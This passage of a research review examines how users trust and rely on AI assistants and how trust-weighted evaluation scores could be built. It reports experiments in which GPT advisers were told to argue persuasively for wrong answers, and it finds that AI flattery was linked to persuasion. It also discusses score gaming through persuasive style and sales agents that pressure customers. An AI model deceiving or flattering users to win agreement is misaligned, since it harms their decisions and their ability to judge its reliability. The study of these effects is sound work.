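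Prolific has started to address this with its HUMAINE Health project, described in its *Leaderboards*, in which practising clinicians check health advice from the same models that the public judges. There is some reason to expect the two groups to disagree. DHInsights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) reports that 300 people who read medical advice without knowing its source rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy than doctors', even when the AI was wrong.

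### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

The cleanest way to test whether trust follows accuracy is to control the assistant's accuracy. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in four preregistered experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

Participants first answered 30 questions about science, logic, probability and general facts, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Each question had two possible answers. The questions were so hard that people in the first two experiments got only 49% right, about the same as guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, was told to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, whether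 or not it was correct.

In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Never right before |
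|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (conversations) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (conversations) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (AI advisers) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (human advisers) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people received feedback, they followed an adviser more if it had a better record, but without feedback the record made no detectable difference. In Experiment 3, people without feedback followed the adviser that had always been wrong more often than the one that had always been right (48% against 38%). That comparison had 97 participants, so the ten-point gap is only about one standard error, which is too small to show that people prefer bad advisers.

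Experiment 2 may also understate how well people can tell advisers apart. Its last question was one the participant felt unsure about, and nearly everyone switched answers, so a good record could barely increase the rate of switching. Experiment 3 is the stronger test because it used the question each participant was most confident of having answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. It also assigned feedback at random, whereas Experiments 1 and 2 were separate studies.

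The 61% in Experiment 1 is less alarming than it looks. Those people had just watched the adviser get all four answers wrong, but they were so unsure of their own answers that the researchers would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. In Experiment 3, where people were confident, the adviser with the same record persuaded 21%, which was not significantly above the roughly 3% expected by chance.

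Experiment 3 also shows why a good track record isn't enough. On the last question, the adviser was always wrong and the participant had always started with the right answer. The 67% who followed the previously helpful adviser had good reason to trust it in general, but that trust led them to give up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of.

### Noticing errors without learning from them

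People had some ability to spot false claims. Across the experiments, advisers arguing for the truth had little or no advantage when the participant was 50% confident in their original answer, but an estimated advantage of about 17 percentage points when the participant was 90% confident. People need to know something about a subject to resist a bad argument. But confidence was a poor guide to knowledge, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

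Without feedback, spotting errors in one conversation didn't make people more careful in later ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, an adviser that was always right persuaded people 83% of the time when they disagreed, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 53% of the time. Yet in the fifth conversation, the two were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

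The design kept participants from judging the adviser by how often it agreed with them. It agreed with each participant in exactly two of the first four conversations, and the participant had been right about exactly two of the questions. Someone who consults an assistant about their own profession can often compare its answers with what they know, so they may learn whether to trust it faster than these participants did. But people mostly consult assistants about things they don't know, and they may not learn the right answer for months, if ever.

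Trust also seemed to start high. In the first conversation of Experiment 4, AI advisers persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with them. The researchers conclude that bad experiences reduce people's trust in AI advisers more than good ones increase it. The evidence is slightly mixed. In the preregistered comparison, trust did not increase significantly after four correct answers, but that comparison was skewed because the adviser was right more often in the early conversations than in the last one. In a fairer comparison, chosen afterwards, trust rose from 74% to 90%.

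High initial trust is reasonable. A person who does no better than a coin flip on these questions should follow any adviser they expect to do better, and today's assistants usually would. Trust becomes a problem when an assistant is worse than people expect and they get no sign of it.

### Human advisers and flattery

In Experiment 4, some participants had another participant as their adviser. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with AI advisers 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time. As the table shows, a good record helped the AI but made no significant difference for humans.

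The human advisers weren't experts. They had taken the same quiz, often had to argue against their own answer, and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when defending the correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One wrote that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Their bad arguments may have made people less likely to believe them when they were right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether people would follow a chatbot over a doctor.

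The researchers also used another model to label 3,563 conversations and examined which tactics were associated with persuasion. Flattery had the most consistent link. When the AI flattered participants in its opening message, the odds that it would persuade them were about 2.5 times as high, equivalent to persuading about 79% of people instead of, for example, 60%. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, however, and a model may flatter people who already seem ready to agree. The randomised sycophancy experiments make a causal effect more plausible. Flattery probably isn't the main reason people followed the AI, since GPT-5 was still very persuasive despite flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

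Conversation made people much more likely to follow advice. In Experiment 3, 17% of participants who received only a one-line message with the adviser's answer followed it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. People also used feedback to judge the one-line messages, following them 25% of the time after a perfect record and 6% after a very poor one. They seem able to learn whom to believe from evidence about past answers, without any rapport.

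### Expressed confidence and visible bias

Users who don't know an assistant's track record may rely on how an answer sounds. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared the probability that models assigned to their own answers with people's estimates after reading the models' explanations. People tended to overestimate accuracy. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and readers put it at 80%, the 20-point difference is what the researchers call a calibration gap. They also found a discrimination gap, meaning that people were worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones.

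Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, which is worrying because long answers do well on Chatbot Arena. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence narrowed both gaps. So models can have useful information about their own reliability that their usual wording doesn't convey.

Users lose trust in a falsely confident assistant if they find out about its errors. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confident errors reduced people's trust, which then recovered very slowly, and their results in the game also suffered. As in Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback, participants soon learned whether an answer was right. The study also shows that trust can end up too low, in which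 case people who stop listening to a system after a few bad answers lose the benefit of many later good ones.

Trust can fall even when an assistant helps. In *Biased AI improves human decision-making but reduces trust*, Lai, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from politically neutral or partisan versions of GPT-4o. People with a partisan assistant did better and were more engaged, particularly when its politics differed from their own. Yet participants underestimated how much the partisan versions helped and overestimated how much the neutral one did. A visible slant probably made people think harder about what they were reading. An evaluator who went by trust alone would have preferred the neutral version, which helped less, though these results don't show that developers should make assistants partisan.

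### Trust questionnaires and what people do

Most studies measure trust with a questionnaire. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the most widely used one on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. Its designers had intended it to measure a single scale from distrust to trust, but the answers fitted better when trust and distrust were treated as separate scales. A person can find an assistant generally dependable and still be wary of it, and averaging all their answers into one score would make them look indifferent.

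A trust questionnaire can be consistent without predicting behaviour well. *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)* (Kopka, Majeed and colleagues, 2025) presents a ten-item scale, tested on 385 people in the UK who received AI advice about a medical scenario. Answers to the items agreed closely with one another. Trust scores had a correlation of 0.67 with an older, general questionnaire, but only 0.37 with reliance on the advice.

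A correlation of 0.37 means that differences in trust account for about 14% (0.37 squared) of the variation in reliance. If both followed bell curves, a person with above-average trust would have a 62% chance of also showing above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A correlation of this size is useful for research on large groups but a weak basis for predicting what any particular user will do. The questionnaire can still be a good measure of trust, since trust is only one influence on reliance.

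The link between trusting an assistant and following its advice can change direction depending on how researchers group people. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice, with a correlation of 0.43 across all participants. Within each of the three groups that saw a different type of explanation, the correlation was negative, though not significantly so in one. This can happen if some types of explanation make people both trust the system more and follow its advice more, while the more trusting people within each group follow it slightly less. A developer who saw only the overall figure might wrongly conclude that increasing a particular user's trust would make that user follow more advice.

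Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more. They avoided asking experts because they feared looking incompetent. Making chatbots less trusted or professors more trusted wouldn't change this.

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people's judgments of an adviser sometimes reflected its quality better than their decisions to follow it did. In Experiment 1, participants rated how likely they would be to follow the never-right adviser in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% had just followed it. In Experiment 2, people who got no feedback correctly thought that the always-right adviser had made fewer errors than the others, yet they followed all three about equally. Participants were much worse at working out why an adviser was wrong. Even after feedback, they thought an adviser that had been instructed to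 mislead them was about as likely to have made honest mistakes.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Reliance and reported trust need separate measures, and neither measure shows whether people relied on an assistant at the right times. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats reliance as a series of case-by-case decisions. To judge those decisions, an evaluator has to know which advice was right.

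Suppose three people each get advice on 100 questions with two possible answers, and the advice is right 80 times. Anyone who rejects the advice picks the other answer.

| User | Advice followed | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Rejects mostly bad advice | 80 | 76 | 16 | 92 |
| Rejects advice at random | 80 | 64 | 4 | 68 |

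The last two users follow the same amount of advice and might give the same answers on a trust questionnaire, but one makes 24 more correct decisions than the other. The user who rejects advice at random would do better by following all of it. Urging people to be more sceptical can therefore do harm if it doesn't help them decide which advice to doubt.

In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, people followed AI advisers 78% of the time when the advice was right and 63% when it was wrong. They followed human advisers 65% and 33% of the time, respectively. Since the advice was right about half the time by design, people chose the correct answer roughly 58% of the time with the AI and 66% with a human. The headline result was that the AI was more persuasive, but people may have made slightly worse decisions with it, though the difference could be due to chance. They would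 almost certainly have done better with an AI that hadn't been instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

People's habits matter as well as their final choices. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reviews a questionnaire by Hou and colleagues that distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use of AI in solving problems. The review also recommends measuring dependency separately, since someone can be preoccupied with an assistant without trusting it much. Such questionnaires are easy to run, but they record what people say about their behaviour, so logs of what people checked would be better evidence. In the fact-checking study, one participant reported checking the evidence because they didn't trust the system. If they then followed correct advice, a count of advice followed would not distinguish them from someone who accepted it without checking.

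### How far these experiments apply

Jones and colleagues' first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The fourth used American adults with an average age of 37. They also learned from feedback, but the experiment had no group without feedback, so the main finding about people without feedback comes only from students. HUMAINE has a much broader sample, but only from two rich English-speaking countries.

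The sessions were also short. Conversations in the first experiment averaged just over a minute, and five of them are a poor substitute for months of using the same assistant. Over that time, people might learn where the assistant is weak, or they might stop checking its answers. Participants were told not to look anything up, so the experiments didn't measure how often people would verify an answer when they could.

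An assistant that is deliberately wrong every time is useful in experiments, but most real assistants are not like that. Their errors are rarer, which makes them harder for users to learn from. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, someone who checks ten of its answers has a 60% chance of finding no mistakes. Deliberate falsehoods might also be more convincing than unintentional ones, because they are meant to persuade, or less convincing, because the model has to argue against what it would normally say.

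Participants also had no financial reason to answer correctly, and they might have been more careful if they had. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred advice from AI, but that neither AI nor human advice changed their choices when those choices carried real incentives. Jones and colleagues measured answers to quiz questions a few minutes after each conversation began, so we don't know how many of the people who switched would have bet money on their new answer, or still believed it a week later.

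## How a trust-weighted score could be built, and the objections to it

People's stated trust in an assistant is a poor guide to whether they rely on it at the right times, so a trust-weighted score needs a better source for its weights. Researchers have proposed taking the weights from people's stated preferences, fitting them to verified outcomes, or measuring how well people and assistants perform together.

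### Asking people what they would trade

Any benchmark that combines several measures has weights, even if they are all equal, and its developers normally choose them. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (Waggoner, 2026) proposes deriving the weights from the preferences of the people affected, using a market research method called conjoint analysis. Respondents choose between hypothetical products, and a statistical model estimates from their choices how much each feature matters to them. A patient might choose between an assistant that is 90% accurate but never admits doubt and one that is 80% accurate but says when it is unsure.

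Waggoner converts each group's preferences into weights, averages the groups and, in the simplest version, scores an assistant as

*B* = Σ *w*ₖ*M*ₖ,

where *M*ₖ is its result on measure *k* and *w*ₖ is the weight of that measure. An ordinary leaderboard is the special case in which developers fix all the weights. In Waggoner's scheme the weights also move part of the way towards each new round of survey results. If a measure has a weight of 0.30, the latest survey implies 0.50 and the update covers a fifth of the gap, the new weight is 0.34. This avoids sudden jumps, though a model's score can then change when the model hasn't.

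The proposal is purely theoretical, and one step probably needs correcting. Waggoner measures a feature's importance by adding up the values that respondents place on its possible levels. Analysts often scale these values to add up to zero for each feature, which would make every feature look equally important. Conjoint studies usually use the gap in value between the best and worst levels instead. Even then, accuracy will seem to matter more in a survey that offers 50% or 99% than in one that offers 85% or 87%.

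People also can't put a sensible value on something they don't understand. Someone who has never noticed an assistant confidently stating a falsehood may not care much about candour. Still, these choices are probably better evidence than thumbs-up ratings, because respondents compare described qualities and no assistant is present to flatter them.

### Fitting weights to outcomes

An evaluator could instead give more weight to the measures that best predict results. The clearest test of this used conversations by human sales staff. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge's ratings with payment records from a Chinese matchmaking platform that sells its services to parents seeking partners for their adult children. The judge rated 60 sales conversations on seven qualities, and 25 of those conversations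 had led to a purchase.

| Measure | Correlation with purchases |
|---|---|
| Finding out what the customer needs | 0.37 |
| Pacing (knowing when to press on or pause) | 0.35 |
| Empathy | 0.18 |
| Remembering what the customer said | 0.02 |
| All seven qualities, original weights | 0.27 |
| All seven qualities, new weights | 0.35 |

The new weights doubled the share of pacing to 40% and cut memory from 10% to zero. Chen and colleagues had designed them after a pilot with 14 conversations, so the improvement doesn't come entirely from fitting and testing on the same data. But this set was also the best of six they compared on the 60 conversations. As a further check, they ran four rounds of fitting weights to 45 of the conversations and testing them on the other 15. The average correlation was 0.29, against 0.18 for equal weights, but the results varied enormously between rounds.

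This is weak evidence that the new weights are better. The correlations have margins of error of about ±0.2, more than twice the improvement, and the score for finding out what the customer needs predicted purchases on its own as well as the reweighted total did. Chen and colleagues also point out that better pacing may not cause sales, since a willing buyer can make any seller's pacing look good.

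A bigger problem is that purchases don't measure users' welfare. In a set of successful sales conversations, trust broke down after the purchase in half of them, and 43% of them mentioned a refund. Some customers were elderly parents who had bought on impulse late at night, and the staff routinely made customers feel they had to act quickly. Weights fitted to purchases could therefore reward pressuring users. For a medical assistant, the weights would have to be fitted to something like whether users sought the right level of care.

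### Scoring the person and the assistant together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. Their project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes the result as

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*),

where *Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human time. The evaluator also tests the person without the AI and the AI without the person. Suppose a person working alone solves 60 of 100 problems, the assistant alone solves 70 and the two together solve 78. The assistant has then added 18 to what the person could do, and the person has added 8 to what the assistant could do. Recording human time matters too, because an assistant whose work needs forty minutes of checking is a very different product from one whose work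 needs five.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest dividing real software problems among four groups: developers alone, the AI alone, developers working alongside the AI, and developers exchanging work with it in turns. The evaluators would record how many problems each group solved, how long it took and whether developers were right to accept or override the AI's suggestions. They would also test developers without AI before and after, which should show whether they are learning from the assistant or losing skills by relying on it.

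Some benchmarks of this kind already exist. *CentaurBench* (2026) compares models on how well they augment and how well they automate real-world work. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses coding tasks that leading agents can't finish without guidance and that would take people a long time by hand. These tasks make collaboration necessary, but they can't measure how often it helps in ordinary work, and agents will be able to finish them without guidance as they improve.

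Both position papers also argue for steering AI development away from replacing workers. An evaluator doesn't have to share that aim to accept the narrower point that a test without a user can't measure how well an assistant works with one.

### A score based on what users follow

A simple score can combine accuracy with reliance. Suppose a right answer brings a benefit of 1 if the user follows it, a wrong answer costs *c* if the user follows it, and an answer that the user ignores has no effect. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *r* is the share of right answers that users follow and *w* is the share of wrong answers that they follow, the average benefit per question is

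*S* = *ar* − *c*(1 − *a*)*w*.

In this invented example, assistants A and B are equally accurate, but B's users are much better at noticing its errors, perhaps because it flags uncertain answers.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Right answers that users follow | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that users follow | 80% | 30% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
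| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 5 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 10 | −0.39 | 0.32 |

With a penalty of 5, assistant A scores 0.85 × 0.95 − 5 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.21. It would need an accuracy of about 92% to match B's 0.54, so the difference in how people use the two assistants is worth about seven points of accuracy.

Now suppose users report trust of 0.9 in A and 0.7 in B. Multiplying accuracy by reported trust gives A a score of 0.77 and B a score of 0.60, which reverses their order. This formula rewards A because people believe it even when it is wrong, which is what makes it more dangerous.

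The formula's assumption that ignored answers have no effect is often false. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the AI's verdict followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice. Those who also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations, followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice.

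With a penalty of 5, the formula gives −0.19 for the bare verdict and −0.23 for the fuller display, so the bare verdict looks slightly better. But in a yes-or-no task, rejecting right advice is also a mistake. People with the fuller display made more correct decisions overall, 66.9% against 61.8%, and would have reached 75% by always following the advice. For tasks like this, an evaluator also has to assign values to rejecting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

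It also helps to know what users would have done without the assistant. If they could score 0.40 with a search engine, assistant A makes them worse off and B makes them better off. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that the evaluator knows each user's own answer from before they saw the AI's advice. It defines reliance as how often people choose the AI's answer when it differs from their own. People can lose out by relying on the AI too much or too little overall, or by relying on it at the wrong times, and the paper separates these two losses.

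For example, suppose a user and an assistant answer 100 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 60, of which 55 are right, and disagree on 40. On 30 of the disagreements, the assistant is right 27 times. On the other 10, which concern the user's own job, the user is right 8 times. The best policy is to follow the assistant on the 30 and ignore it on the 10, which gives 90 correct answers. A user who always follows the assistant gets 84, and the whole loss comes from relying on it too often. A user who follows it in 30 disagreements picked at random relies on it as often as the best policy does, but averages only 79.5 correct answers.

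The first user should learn where the assistant is weak, while the second needs clearer signs of which answers to doubt.

Users can also follow advice partially. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) discusses a measure called weight of advice, which also works for numerical estimates. If somebody guesses that a repair will cost £100, hears £200 from the assistant and settles on £150, they have moved halfway to the assistant's figure, so the weight is 0.5. For a long answer that mixes good and bad advice, an evaluator would have to track which parts the user acted on.

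### Would developers just game the new score?

Developers will optimize for any trust-weighted score that matters commercially. If the score includes reported trust, they can raise it by making the assistant more charming. A score based on reliance is harder to game because it falls when people follow more wrong answers.

A more persuasive style can still raise the score. Suppose it makes users follow 5% more of all answers, right and wrong alike. The score then rises whenever accuracy is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 83% when *c* is 5. Both assistants in the example are just above that threshold, so persuasion would raise their scores very slightly. The increase is justified, because at that level of accuracy following every answer is better than following none. But a developer with a very accurate model could gain more from persuasion than from helping users spot the remaining errors.

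Mishra and colleagues found a display that had this kind of effect. When people could see that the photographs and the specifications had led to the same verdict, they followed the advice more, whether or not it was right. The researchers had chosen the cars so that this agreement was unrelated to accuracy. A developer could add such reassuring details to a product and describe them as transparency.

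The best protection against gaming is to publish the two rates of following separately, so that readers can see when both have risen. Evaluators should also recruit their own participants and keep the questions private. Kulveit and colleagues add that evaluators need to know that a signal from usage logs measures what they claim before anyone optimises against it. A user may copy an answer to check it, for instance. These steps make gaming harder but can't rule it out, so evaluators would have to keep checking the score against outcomes.

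### Whose values, and which users?

The penalty of 5 in the example is a value judgement, and a reader who sees only the final scores might not notice it. Ordinary averages also hide a value judgement. Plain accuracy, for example, weights harmless and dangerous errors equally, which is a fairly strange choice for medical advice. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (Gilda and Gilda, 2026) objects mainly to evaluators who take an average without acknowledging that doing so is a choice.

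As with penalties for wrong answers, publishing results at several costs mostly deals with this. In the example, B is better at any cost above about 0.57, so most readers wouldn't need to agree on an exact figure. Conjoint surveys also make the judgement visible, but they don't remove it. Somebody still has to decide how much each group counts. Waggoner leaves that open but mentions population size and institutional priority as possible grounds.

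Users also want different things. Suppose patients weight accuracy, candour and speed at 50%, 40% and 10%, and programmers weight them at 50%, 10% and 40%. Assistant X scores 90, 40 and 90 on these qualities, and assistant Y scores 80, 85 and 50. Patients should prefer Y, by 79 to 70, and programmers should prefer X, by 85 to 68.5. If the evaluator averages the two groups, X wins by 77.5 to about 74, and patients get bad advice about which assistant to use.

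The obvious reply is to publish separate scores for different uses. This works for patients and programmers but has limits, since every extra group needs its own sample. People also differ in how well they work with AI, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that skill first. Otherwise, an assistant that happened to get more experienced testers would look better than it is.

### Slow studies and fast-changing models

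Outcome studies take months, and developers may have replaced the model by then. They also need many decisions, because serious errors are rare but strongly affect the score. If evaluators recorded 100 independent decisions for each assistant in the example, the gap of 0.33 between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.23. With 1,000 decisions each, the standard error would be about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a gap of that size but not a much smaller one.

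Kulveit and colleagues propose using cheap standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated or simplified teamwork while developers are still changing the design, and tests with real participants for systems close to release. They wouldn't let simulated users replace real participants in the final stage.

An outcome study can also remain useful after the model it tested is no longer in use. Its most valuable finding may be that some quick measure, such as how clearly an assistant marks its doubtful answers, predicts good decisions. Evaluators could then apply that measure to new models within hours. They would have to repeat the study from time to time, because the relationship could fail as models and users change, or as developers start to train for the measure. Gilda and Gilda sensibly suggest that published scores should carry an expiry date.

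### Calibration and ranking

An evaluator could test calibration if trials are too slow, but *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) shows that for a broad class of yes-or-no decisions, calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be the best one to rely on. The paper used 400 simulated datasets to compare a well-calibrated model with a badly calibrated one that ranked the cases correctly from least to most likely. The badly calibrated model consistently allowed better decisions, but an evaluator using common measures, including accuracy and the Brier score, could have chosen the other.

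This is possible because a decision-maker needs only a cut-off. Suppose a model's stated confidence in four answers is 99%, 95%, 90% and 80%, but their true chances of being right are 90%, 70%, 50% and 20%. Someone who wants to act only on answers that are at least 70% likely to be right can do so by following those with a stated confidence of 95% or more.

Vashistha and Farahi recommend a measure called AUC. Applied to an assistant's confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% for a useless signal and 100% for a perfect one.

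This argument is correct for an organisation that can test a model and set its own cut-off. An ordinary user will probably take "80% sure" at face value and follow the answer even when it has only a 20% chance of being right. Calibration therefore still matters for consumer assistants, and an evaluator should report it alongside AUC.

### A good average with a bad part

A composite score can hide a serious weakness. Gilda and Gilda give the example of a model that scores 0.92 for reasoning, 0.95 for fluency, 0.88 for coherence and 0.41 for factual accuracy. Its average is a respectable 0.79, but most users would care a great deal about its low factual accuracy.

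They suggest ranking models by their weakest score when one failure undermines everything else, as when a well-written answer is false. For other purposes, an evaluator could choose a score between the average and the minimum. Giving half the total weight to the lowest score and dividing the rest equally would put this model at 0.66.

Ranking models by their weakest score instead of their average can change the order a lot. When Gilda and Gilda re-ranked 54 models on HELM Lite, a public leaderboard with ten tests, none of the top five by average was in the top five by weakest score. One model moved 21 places, but the full rankings were still fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

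The tests use different scales, which weakens this result. Models tended to score lowest on HELM Lite's translation test, where a leading model might get 0.26 on a measure of overlap with a reference text. Ranking models by their lowest score therefore largely meant ranking them by translation. An evaluator who wants to use the weakest part must first decide what counts as an acceptable result on each test. Once those minimums are set, there is less need to use the lowest raw score.

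### The case for plain benchmarks

Plain benchmarks are cheap enough to run on every candidate version, and other people can repeat them with the same questions and marking rule. If software marks the answers, flattery and a confident tone don't raise a model's score. A trust-weighted score that depends on human participants lacks at least one of these advantages.

If users follow right answers equally often whichever assistant gives them, and the same is true of wrong answers, the formula above always gives the most accurate assistant the highest score, however heavily it penalizes errors. Reliance can change the order only when those rates differ between assistants, either because people follow one assistant more often overall or because its users are better at telling good answers from bad. Defenders of benchmarks could reasonably ask for evidence that such differences are large among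 today's leading models, and there isn't much yet.

Benchmarks also tend to agree with one another. Epoch AI compared the rankings of models on 15 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this agreement to put 41 benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Roughly, the expected score is

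1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when *C* equals *D*. Because some models have taken several of the tests, the method can compare models that have never taken the same one, and the scale keeps working after older benchmarks become too easy.

This agreement makes it less likely that a high overall score reflects the quirks of a single test. Someone choosing between a current model and one from three years ago can safely rely on the index. But much of the agreement comes from comparing models of different ages, since newer ones are better at almost everything. Epoch AI acknowledges that this helps explain some of the high correlations, even on benchmarks where current models differ. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also finds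 a smaller second pattern after removing general capability.

Buyers usually choose between models of about the same age, where the correlations are presumably weaker. Agreement among benchmarks also does not establish criterion validity, because tests that all leave out the user can agree and still miss the same problem. In the Oxford trial, the models' medical exam scores were high but had little relation to how well people did with the models' help.

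### One score or a profile?

A single weighted score is most useful when one organisation is choosing an assistant for one job. A hospital choosing an assistant for its patients can estimate how serious an error would be, test the candidates with its own patients and rank them. A public leaderboard serves people with different needs, and no set of weights will suit them all.

For the public, a profile of separate measures seems better than a single score. It could give accuracy, the share of given answers that are wrong, pass^k, and the rates at which users follow right and wrong answers. It should also compare users' decisions with those of people who didn't have the assistant, and state who the users were and when the test took place. Readers could then apply their own weights, which they would need only if no assistant was better on every measure.

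A profile has drawbacks too. Companies will advertise whichever line makes them look best, and busy readers may look only at the first line or make their own rough average. A website that let people enter their intended use and how serious an error would be, and then calculated a score from the profile, would help with both problems. The default settings would still influence most visitors, so the site should explain them.

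Minimum standards can prevent the worst results of averaging, whichever format an evaluator chooses. The matchmaking company applied one when it tested two versions of its AI sales agent. It approved the version with the slightly lower quality score, 2.91 out of 5 against 2.99, because the other failed a safety test on recognising when a customer was politely saying no.
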